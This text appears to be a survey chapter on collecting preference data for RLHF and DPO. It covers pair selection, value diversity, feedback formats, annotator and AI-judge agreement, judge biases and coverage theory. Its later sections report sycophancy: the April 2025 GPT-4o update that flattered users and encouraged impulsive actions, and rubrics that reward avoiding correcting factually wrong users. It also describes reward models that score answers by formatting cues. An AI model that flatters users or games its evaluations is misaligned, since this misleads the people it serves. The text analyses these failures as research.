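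Pairing the best response with the worst becomes less reliable only when many responses are sampled. Xiao and colleagues tested this method on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each in a base version that they fine-tuned themselves and in the developer's instruct version. Results fluctuated or fell as they drew more responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 45.2% with five responses per prompt and 46.9% with 20, then dropped to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

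To find a better rule, they drew 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and fitted a bell curve to the scores, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They marked seven points: the minimum, $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$, $\mu+2\sigma$ and the maximum. Taking the response nearest each point gives 21 possible pairs, and they trained each of the four models on each kind of pair, 84 runs in all. The best results generally came from a chosen response at the maximum or $\mu+2\sigma$ and a rejected one at $\mu-2\sigma$. The table shows length-controlled win rates:

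| Model | Before DPO | Best against worst of 5 | Best against worst of 200 | Best of 200 against $\mu-2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 7.5% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 23.8% | 45.2% | 43.1% | 48.1% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 6.9% | 16.0% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 17.6% | 31.0% | 33.5% | 34.2% |

Moving the rejected response away from the minimum added between 0.7 and 5.0 points. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so chance alone can shift a win rate by a point or two, and the smallest gain could be noise. The rejected response's position mattered less for some models than for others. With the best response as chosen, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored within half a point of its 48.1% when the rejected response was at $\mu-\sigma$ or at the mean. The instruct version of Mistral fell to 28.9% with the rejected response at the mean, well below its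 result when the best response was paired with the worst. Pairs with very small gaps gave poor results for every model. When the rejected response was at $\mu+2\sigma$ and the chosen one at the maximum, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached only 25.9%, barely above its starting point.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor results of pairing the best response with the worst to overfitting. Training loss was the lowest of the six datasets they tracked, yet the resulting models were worse. The best and worst of 200 responses are outliers, and the model may learn their peculiarities instead of anything general. The researchers also argue mathematically that the expected gap between the two extremes is approximately $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ for $n$ samples. As the gap widens, $\log\sigma(\cdot)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, flattens out, and the model learns less from the pair. This argument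 is loose because it puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which uses the policy's implicit scores. Those start at zero for every pair, however far apart the reward model's scores are. The outlier explanation is more convincing, though the experiments don't test it directly.

For practical use, they propose a simpler rule: take the best of all $n$ responses as chosen and the worst of five random ones as rejected. All four models improved as $n$ grew from 5 to 200, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly after 100. The researchers describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, but on a bell curve it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The rule probably works because it avoids the very worst responses, not because it selects one near $\mu-2\sigma$.

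Other rules also consider what the model already prefers. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps existing pairs with a small difference between DPO's implicit rewards, since these are the hard cases. It reports better results than a method based on score margins. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) multiplies each possible pair's score gap $\Delta q$ by $\sigma(-\hat z)$, where $\hat z$ estimates how strongly the model already favours the better response, and selects the pair with the highest product. For example, it would choose a pair with a gap of 6 and $\hat z = 0$, whose product is 3, over a pair with a gap of 8 and $\hat z = 3$, whose product is about 0.4.

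### A worked example

Here are eight invented responses to the question about the wine stain, in the order the model wrote them, with invented scores out of 10:

| Response | Advice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Blot, rinse in cold water, wash | 6 |
| B | Take the shirt to a dry cleaner | 4 |
| C | Blot, cover with salt, rinse, wash | 8 |
| D | Blot, apply dish soap, rinse | 7 |
| E | Wash the shirt as usual | 5 |
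| F | As C, plus a warning not to tumble-dry the shirt until the stain has gone | 10 |
| G | Blot, then the same sentence over and over | 2 |
| H | The same as A in other words | 6 |

The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2.3, so $\mu-2\sigma$ is 1.4. The rules give these pairs:

| Rule | Pair or pairs |
|---|---|
| Best against worst | F over G |
| Best against random | F over any other response, for example E |
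| Minimum gap of 5 points | F over E, F over B, F over G, C over G, D over G |
| Best against $\mu-2\sigma$ | F over G |
| Best of all against worst of five | F over B, if the five are A to E |
| Score gap weighted by the model's current preference | F over B, if $\hat z$ is 3 for pairs with G and zero for the rest |

With eight responses, the one nearest $\mu-2\sigma$ is the worst one. The two rules pick different responses only when the sample is large enough to contain responses well below that point.

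G also shows why the worst response can be a poor choice. A pair with G teaches the model to avoid repeating itself in this way, which it may rarely do anyway. B is sensible but doesn't help someone who wants to clean the shirt at home, and the model may often give answers like it.

### Choosing pairs before anyone judges them

Every rule in the table needs a score for every response. A reward model can easily score hundreds of answers per prompt, but people can't judge that many. With active learning, only the pairs estimated to be most informative are sent to the judge.

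*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) compared one such method with random choice in online DPO. The method picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap between implicit scores. Across four models with up to 7 billion parameters, it had no consistent advantage in win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was stability. With one of the judges, randomly chosen pairs lowered Gemma-2B's scores on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, because some runs collapsed, while active selection left them almost unchanged. Oh and colleagues suggest that the current model's own responses are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. They tested only one active method, which favoured large implicit gaps, whereas the difficulty-based filter keeps small ones.

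### Near-identical samples

Responses A and H in the example give the same advice, so a preference between them can only concern wording. Feedback can compare two kinds of answer only if both appear among the sampled responses. If all eight had recommended blotting and cold water, no rule for choosing pairs could have shown whether people would rather hear about a dry cleaner.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) studied this problem for answers that reflect different values. Someone who tells a chatbot about a loss may want religious comfort or secular advice. If the model offers only secular advice, the judges' choices won't show that some people want religious comfort.

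The researchers used two scales from survey research. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among a default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and three others selected to differ in values. Opinions within each country varied widely on both scales. The researchers then gave the same everyday prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of participants scored within the models' range.

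The 41% figure covers only the cases where participants chose something other than the default answer. American participants picked the default 61% of the time, and Indian participants picked it 35% of the time.

Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, since it varies the words more than the values behind them. With ordinary sampling, 15% of four-response sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one, averaged across models. Zhang and colleagues instead use negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely in the same set. They prompt a single model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". These shares rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction didn't mention any particular values.

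To test the effect on training, they took prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and obtained responses in three ways. GPT-4o labelled the responses according to one value at a time, and the researchers trained models to favour that value. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO beat its original version on the value in question, where 50% means no change:

| Target value | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, contrasting responses |
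|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

A pool of 21 models hardly helped, because their answers reflected much the same values. But the experiment favours the method, since the instruction was to express diverse values and the test measured values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the same benefit for other kinds of preference. The contrasting answers are also less on-policy than ordinary samples, because the model wrote them under an instruction it won't have in normal use.

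Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all the responses. In the first turn of each conversation, people chose among three contrasting answers and one default answer. In later turns, they chose among four contrasting answers. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare opinions on the same responses. The annotators had to know some English, and 69% of those in India were men. Zhang and colleagues therefore provide subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education.

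## Who gives feedback and in what form

Once a developer has the responses, a person or a program has to judge them, and the form of the judgement limits what the model can learn. Responses C and F to the question about the wine stain differ only in that F warns against tumble-drying the shirt. A judge who prefers F could record this in several ways:

| Format | Example | What the trainer learns | What is missing |
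|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | F is better than C | Which response is better | By how much, and why |
| Graded choice | F is slightly better than C | Roughly how much better | Why |
| Ranking | F, C, D, A | The order of several responses | The size of the gaps |
| Separate scores | F gets 5 for correctness and 3 for brevity | Which qualities differ | How to weigh them |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Thumbs-up for F | Whether one response was acceptable | Whether another would have been better |
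| Edit | The judge adds the warning to C | Which words needed changing | Whether a quite different answer would be better |
| Written critique | "C should mention the dryer" | The reason | A number to train on |

Graded choices need a small change to the reward-model loss. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, gave annotators six verdicts, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and asked for a reason in 10 to 50 words. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, describe how the reward models for Llama 2-Chat and UltraFeedback use the strength of such a verdict. They subtract a margin $m$, scaled by a constant $\alpha$, from the difference between the scores:

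$$\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \alpha\, m\big)$$

If the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, a margin of $\alpha m = 1$ raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, which is the loss for equal scores without a margin. The reward model therefore has to separate the scores further for a pair rated "much better" than for one rated "slightly better".

A yes-or-no label can record whether a single response is acceptable, which a comparison can't do. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so the better of two responses may still be unacceptable. Safe RLHF, a method in the survey by Jiang and colleagues, adds a safe-or-unsafe label for each response to the comparisons, and trains the reward model to put safe and unsafe responses on opposite sides of zero. Edits allow finer feedback, since a trainer can reward or penalise only the words that changed. Developers also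 use critiques to train a second model to critique new responses.

For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A developer can then decide how long or technical the answers should be without collecting new labels. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that language models asked to assess responses matched people's scores best on a scale from 0 to 5.

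### Rankings

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36.

These pairs are not independent, because a labeller who ranks F above C and C above D has also ranked F above D. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 4.6 bits of information, compared with 6 bits for six independent choices. For nine responses, the figures are 18.5 and 36 bits. One mistake can also affect several pairs, since a labeller who misreads one of nine responses may get all eight of its comparisons wrong.

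When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, since each response could influence $K-1$ separate updates. They instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and averaged their losses, which stopped the overfitting. This also saved computation, because the reward model processed each response only once.

The Plackett-Luce model, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist Duncan Luce, treats the ranking as a whole. It assumes that the labeller picks the best response from the full set, then the best of the rest, and so on:

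$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp r(x,y_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp r(x,y_j)}$$

Suppose three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The labeller picks the first as the best with a probability of 67%, then picks the second over the third with a probability of 73%, so the whole order has a probability of 49%. With two responses, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry. The model treats a ranking of nine responses as eight successive choices instead of 36 separate pairs. However, it assumes that a labeller's choice between two responses never depends on what else is in the list.

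### People, models and rules as judges

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after testing how well they recognised harmful outputs and considered the preferences of different demographic groups. The contractors had not written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, they followed instructions to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

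Specialist tasks need judges who can spot a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues required annotators to have relevant degrees for science questions, work experience for code and fluency for tasks in other languages. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. They could search the internet but not use language models.

AI judges are cheaper and faster than human annotators, and a developer can change their instructions at any time. A reward model is faster still, but its preferences come from its training data. Fixed rules need no judge. Jiang and colleagues list several, such as preferring the forum answer with more upvotes, a larger model's response to a smaller one's, or GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's. These rules are noisy. The last one, for example, mislabels a pair whenever GPT-3.5 gave the better answer.

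### How often people agree

Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, which had produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Percentages like these are hard to compare, because two people who guess between two options already agree half the time. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If observed agreement is 80% and chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.6. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

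Filtering can raise kappa considerably. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the researchers kept the three most similar annotations for each sample and their contractor removed unreliable annotators. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, but they also kept the three closest verdicts and dropped samples on which even those differed widely. The 0.89 therefore measures agreement among the labels left after filtering, and new annotators would probably agree less.

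*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik et al., 2026) measured agreement without such filtering. Five experts compared long research reports on computer science, with two experts judging each of 600 pairs. The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. Ties explain much of the disagreement, since agreement rises to 82.9% if pairs where only one expert declared a tie get half credit. Experts also agreed more when the systems that wrote the reports differed clearly in quality. One model's responses to a prompt are often similar, so on-policy sampling may make labelling harder.

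### How often AI judges agree with people

In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, people agreed with one another on about 63% of comparisons when ties were included and 81% when they were excluded (*MindTailor*, 2026). Strong AI judges in that study agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat (*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 2026).

Newer measurements cover more specialised tasks. Hwang and colleagues also tested an AI judge, which scored each report on four measures and averaged the scores. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared reports from automated research, and *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) used experts' preferences to test judges of AI-written research plans. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 online participants judged arguments about a ban on single-use plastics. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) concerns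 conversations with people who have dementia. The last two studies in the table involved narrower judgements. In *PRBench* (2025), the judgement was whether an answer to a professional question met a given criterion, and in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), it was whether a response broke a given rule.

| Study | Human judgements | People with people | AI judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | 600 pairs, two experts each | 55.0% | 51.6% |
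| *The Alien Space of Science* | 10 pairs, five experts each | 58% | Matches 8 of 10 majority verdicts |
| *Training AI Co-Scientists* | 100 samples, three experts each | | 75.3% with the majority, kappa 0.44 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 288 participants, one topic | | 72.0% with the majority |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | 400 pairs, three raters each | | 81.3% with the majority, kappa 0.64 |
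| *PRBench* | 101 tasks, two experts each | Kappa 0.589 | Kappa 0.535 to 0.605 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 responses, six annotators | Kappa within 0.05 of the judge's | 86.7%, kappa 0.71 |

AI judges often agree with people almost as much as two people agree with each other, but this can be a low standard. Matching a majority is also easier than matching one person, because individual quirks partly cancel out. Even judges with similar agreement rates can differ in how much they improve on chance. In *Training AI Co-Scientists*, Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with the majority 73.9% of the time, almost as often as GPT-5-Thinking, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.27. One side probably won most of the comparisons, so a judge could often be right just by favouring that side.

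A judge can also be reliable in one field but not in another. *Before the Action* (2026) compared an AI judge's ranking of 16 models with a ranking based on 1,500 expert judgements. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.97 for financial analysis but 0.53 for biomedical science. Repeatable scores don't guarantee agreement with people either. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators scored 300 responses with an average correlation of 0.967, so differences among them could hardly explain a large disagreement with an AI judge.

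### Biases and attempts to correct them

Some judges favour a response because it comes first or second. *Ideation Arena* (2026) had 11 AI judges compare pairs of research ideas in both orders. Ten gave the same verdict both times in 70.6% to 92.5% of cases, but GPT-4o did so in only 45.0%. Developers can run every comparison in both orders and discard pairs on which the verdict changes, or score each response separately.

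Length is harder to correct for because a longer answer may be more useful. Length-controlled win rates correct a model's test score, but they don't remove the preference for long answers from the training data.

Formatting can also mislead a reward model or inflate its test score. Wang and colleagues point out that in RewardBench, a test of reward models, the correct mathematics answers appear in a box while the incorrect ones follow a heading. A reward model can therefore pick the correct answer by its format, without checking any mathematics.

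Clear guidelines may help human judges concentrate on substance. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), 90.1% of annotators' written reasons mentioned qualities close to those in the guidelines, 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned factors such as similarity to the user's views. But annotators may not notice that style influenced them, or may not mention it.

AI judges also tend to prefer their own writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites later work that links this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, which means the preference can extend to other models' writing. GPT-4 scored every response in UltraFeedback, including some it had written. Using a judge from another model family could reduce this bias, but the same kinds of text may be familiar to that judge too.

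Using several judges doesn't reliably solve the problem, because voting removes only the errors that judges make independently. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight AI judges was less accurate than a single 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences. In *Training AI Co-Scientists*, the majority verdict of three judges agreed with people 69.2% of the time, less often than the best single judge.

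Changing a judge's instructions can help with a bias that the developer has already measured. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a study of suggestions for improving user interfaces, GPT-5.4 was too positive as a judge. Adding one sentence that asked for conservative judgements raised its kappa with people from 0.40 to 0.48. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.591, a larger gain. The average kappa between experts was 0.724.

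### Agreement with the user

A model is sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them when it should correct them. One explanation is that people reward agreement when they compare responses. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on three human datasets. An AI grader scored how far each response agreed with the user, and separately assessed whether the user's claim was valid. The researchers then counted how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one:

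| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable, such as the gap of about 14 points on valid factual claims in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena voters also often rewarded agreement with invalid moral or personal claims, which is more worrying.

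Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the annotators' roles partly explain the differences. Chatbot Arena visitors vote for what they like, HH-RLHF workers imagine that they wrote the request, and Community Alignment was designed to study values. But the responses also came from different models and sampling methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the annotators' roles. They recommend checking and reweighting the data by type of claim, but did not train models on the result. People also find it hard to judge how far a reply endorses the user. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, two experts' ratings had a kappa of 0.80 for how soothing a reply was but only 0.40 for endorsement.

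AI judges can introduce the same bias through their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony criteria rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They selected 20 values likely to cause this problem and wrote two sets of criteria for each, one favouring the value and the other its opposite. They used each set to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt.

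After 1,000 steps, the models trained to favour the values showed inappropriate agreement in 39.88% of tests, compared with 36.93% for their opposites and 37.89% with neutral criteria. The effect is small, but all 20 pairs differed in the same direction and the average gap was still growing. With 20 randomly chosen values, the direction of the difference varied.

### Feedback from ordinary use

Users of a product can give feedback on responses to their own requests, so nobody has to guess what they wanted. A thumbs-up records approval of one response at one moment. The user may not know that the response contains an error, or may approve because it is flattering. Clicks and return visits are even more ambiguous. Someone may keep chatting because the answers are good or because the first three attempts failed.

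The people who leave feedback also select themselves. Many users never press either button, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives no figures for how many ChatGPT users leave ratings or how they differ from the rest, so outsiders can't correct for this selection.

That account followed one of the best-known failures of user feedback. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

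The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can favour agreeable responses. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the ratings, so how much they contributed to the sycophancy is unknown.

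The tests before release had missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the model, but the trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. This feedback was unlikely to reveal the problem if users' approval had helped cause it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called a mistake.

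OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a release and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction may be a better target, but it is harder to measure and the data take longer to collect.

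### Merging different preferences into one label

Developers often collect several judgements of a pair and train on the majority verdict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes behind two datasets. Annotators disagreed about which response was better, with at least one expressing a clear preference, in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find the causes. A pair could have more than one:

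| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Annotators can prefer either answer without being mistaken, but the Bradley-Terry model treats their disagreement as noise, and a majority vote removes it.

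A reward model trained on annotators' combined scores can predict a clear preference even when the annotators were divided. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores. It predicted an average difference of 1.57 points between two responses when annotators agreed, and 1.34 when some clearly preferred one response and others clearly preferred the other.

Keeping every vote doesn't fully solve the problem, because training can still magnify a small majority. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and the reference model writes each kind half the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the votes scores short answers higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of a short answer by $\exp(0.41/\beta)$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is about 58, so the model gives short answers about 98% of the time. It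 would preserve the 60–40 split only if $\beta$ were 1.

Repeated training on a model's own responses may strengthen such tendencies. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) argue that a single verdict mostly reflects the dominant reason for a preference, such as clarity or tone, and that the model drifts towards that quality with each round of training. They asked GPT-4o to infer the reasons behind 10,000 UltraFeedback verdicts. In later rounds, they added instructions to the prompts to preserve the same mix of reasons.

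With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.66 points over the SFT model, 2.11 points more than ordinary repeated DPO did. It also reduced the growth in response length. But GPT-4 made the original UltraFeedback judgments and another model inferred the reasons for them, so the method preserved the inferred mix of reasons of a single AI judge. The experiment doesn't show whether it would also preserve differences between people.

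Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response. These models were better at telling pairs people disagreed about from pairs they agreed on, by 0.16 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A developer could use these predictions to leave contested pairs out of training, or to have the model ask what the user wants. The researchers also found that ordinary AI judges usually picked a clear winner even when people disagreed, and sometimes marked a model down for asking a user to clarify an ambiguous request.

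## Why it matters which model wrote the responses

Even careful judgements give little information about responses unlike the ones the judges saw. Training changes what the model writes, so after a few hundred updates its answers may be longer or politer than any in the dataset, or organised differently. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift.

A reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those in its training data. Suppose people compared answers of 50 to 200 words to a question about a wine stain and usually preferred the longer one. The reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, which matches people's preferences within that range. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards answers of 2,000 words, and the reward model scores them highly even though nobody has judged an answer that long. Having people judge the policy's current answers would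 expose the error.

DPO has a different weakness because it never samples from the policy during training. For each pair, the loss depends only on the probabilities of two fixed responses, so other responses can gain or lose probability without directly affecting the loss.

### A toy example

Suppose a model can answer the question about the wine stain in only three ways: with a sentence, a paragraph or a five-page essay. The reference model gives each a probability of one-third. The dataset compares only the sentence with the paragraph, and people prefer the paragraph 73% of the time, which means a score gap of 1. If $\beta$ is 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the paragraph is 2.72 times as probable as the sentence. Many policies meet this condition:

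| Policy | Sentence | Paragraph | Essay | Predicted preference for the paragraph over the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50% |
| Essay hardly changes | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 73% |
| Essay gains | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 73% |
| Essay disappears | 26.9% | 73.1% | 0% | 73% |

The last three policies have exactly the same loss. Which of them is best depends on what people think of the essay, and the dataset contains no information about that.

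The result of training depends on how the model represents the answers. If it represents them as unrelated, training makes the paragraph more likely and the sentence less likely, and the essay's probability hardly changes. But suppose it represents them only by length, with equal steps from sentence to paragraph and from paragraph to essay. Then it can favour the paragraph over the sentence only by favouring longer answers in general. The essay therefore gains probability, and the paragraph loses it despite being the chosen response. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the essay ends up with more than 99.99% of the probability.

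On-policy data would help here. The starting model writes an essay a third of the time, so 56% of randomly sampled pairs would include at least one essay that judges could reject. But if the starting model wrote an essay once in a hundred answers, 2% of its pairs would include one. Samples from the current weights would contain more essays as training went on, so the judges would see the problem as it grew.

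### Measuring coverage

Coverage describes how well a dataset includes the responses that a good policy would give. A common measure is the largest ratio between the probability of a response under the policy of interest, $\pi$, and its probability under the source of the data, $\mu$:

$$C = \max_{y}\; \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

If the ideal policy gives a response half the time and the source gives it once in a thousand, the ratio is 0.5/0.001, or 500. A low coefficient means good coverage.

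The coefficient limits how much worse a reward model can become when the policy changes. If $\hat r$ is the learned score and $r^*$ the true one, then:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big] \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]$$

Suppose the reward model is perfect except on that one rare response, where the squared error is 10. The average squared error on the source's data is 10/1,000, or 0.01, so the reward model looks excellent. On responses from the ideal policy, the average is 5. Giving more weight to old pairs that the current policy would be likely to write can reduce the mismatch, but it can't supply responses missing from the data.

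For whole texts, the ratio becomes enormous because small differences in each token's probability multiply. Some theorists therefore measure coverage of features, such as length or tone, instead of individual texts. A dataset may then cover a response it doesn't contain, if the responses it does contain vary in the same features.

### The coverage that DPO and PPO need

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares the coverage that offline and online methods need to get close to the ideal policy. The offline method is DPO on fixed pairs, and the "online" method is reinforcement learning, such as PPO, with a reward model fitted to the same pairs. Neither method collects new judgements, but the policy generates new responses in the online method.

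Two coverage conditions limit the ratio between the probability a policy gives a response and the probability the reference model gives it. Global coverage requires this ratio to stay below some constant for every possible policy, so the reference model must give every response a reasonable probability. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. DPO needs global coverage, while online reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, provided that the reward model's scores stay within fixed limits.

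Their proof that DPO can fail also uses three responses. The reference model writes only the first two, and DPO learns their scores almost perfectly. If each implicit score is 0.01 too low and $\beta$ is 0.1, each of the two responses has about 90.5% of its ideal probability, and the missing 9.5% goes to the third response. The reference model never writes that response, so the trained model's KL divergence from it is infinite. DPO's objective was supposed to limit this divergence, but its loss enforces the limit only on responses in the data.

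Reinforcement learning measures the penalty on the policy's own samples. The reference model itself is always an available solution, with a divergence of zero, so the best policy must earn enough extra reward to pay for its penalty. If all scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the extra reward can't exceed $2R$, which gives:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the divergence is at most 20. This limit is so loose that a policy within it could produce a response half the time even if the reference model gave that response a probability of about $e^{-40}$, so Song and colleagues must also assume that the local coverage coefficient is reasonably small. Real language models give every response a nonzero probability, so in practice DPO risks a very large divergence rather than an infinite one. The result is more useful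 as a comparison of the two methods than as a guarantee about either, because the local coefficient is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller.

To test the mechanism, Song and colleagues developed hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on new samples from the current policy, without preference labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% when trained with DPO. Its divergence from the reference model was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 30.7% with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO.

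Some of the benefit of on-policy samples therefore doesn't depend on new feedback. But HyPO did worse than PPO on the summaries, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better. They also cite Tang and colleagues (2024), who tested several explanations for the gap between online and offline training and concluded that on-policy sampling is indispensable.

### Coverage that improves during training

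Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the data, but in repeated on-policy collection the source of the data changes each round. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple version of this process. The current policy writes a batch of pairs, a judge labels them, DPO updates the policy, and the new policy writes the next batch. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the ideal one and writes the relevant responses more often. Each new batch is then more informative than the last.

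The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.
- Each response has a fixed list of numerical features, and the policy adjusts only the weight of each feature. This is called a linear softmax policy.
- Some setting of these weights gives the ideal policy.
- The ideal policy's responses vary in every feature, and the coverage coefficient grows in a regular way with distance from the ideal policy.

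Real language models also change their features during training, and real judges have the biases and disagreements described earlier.

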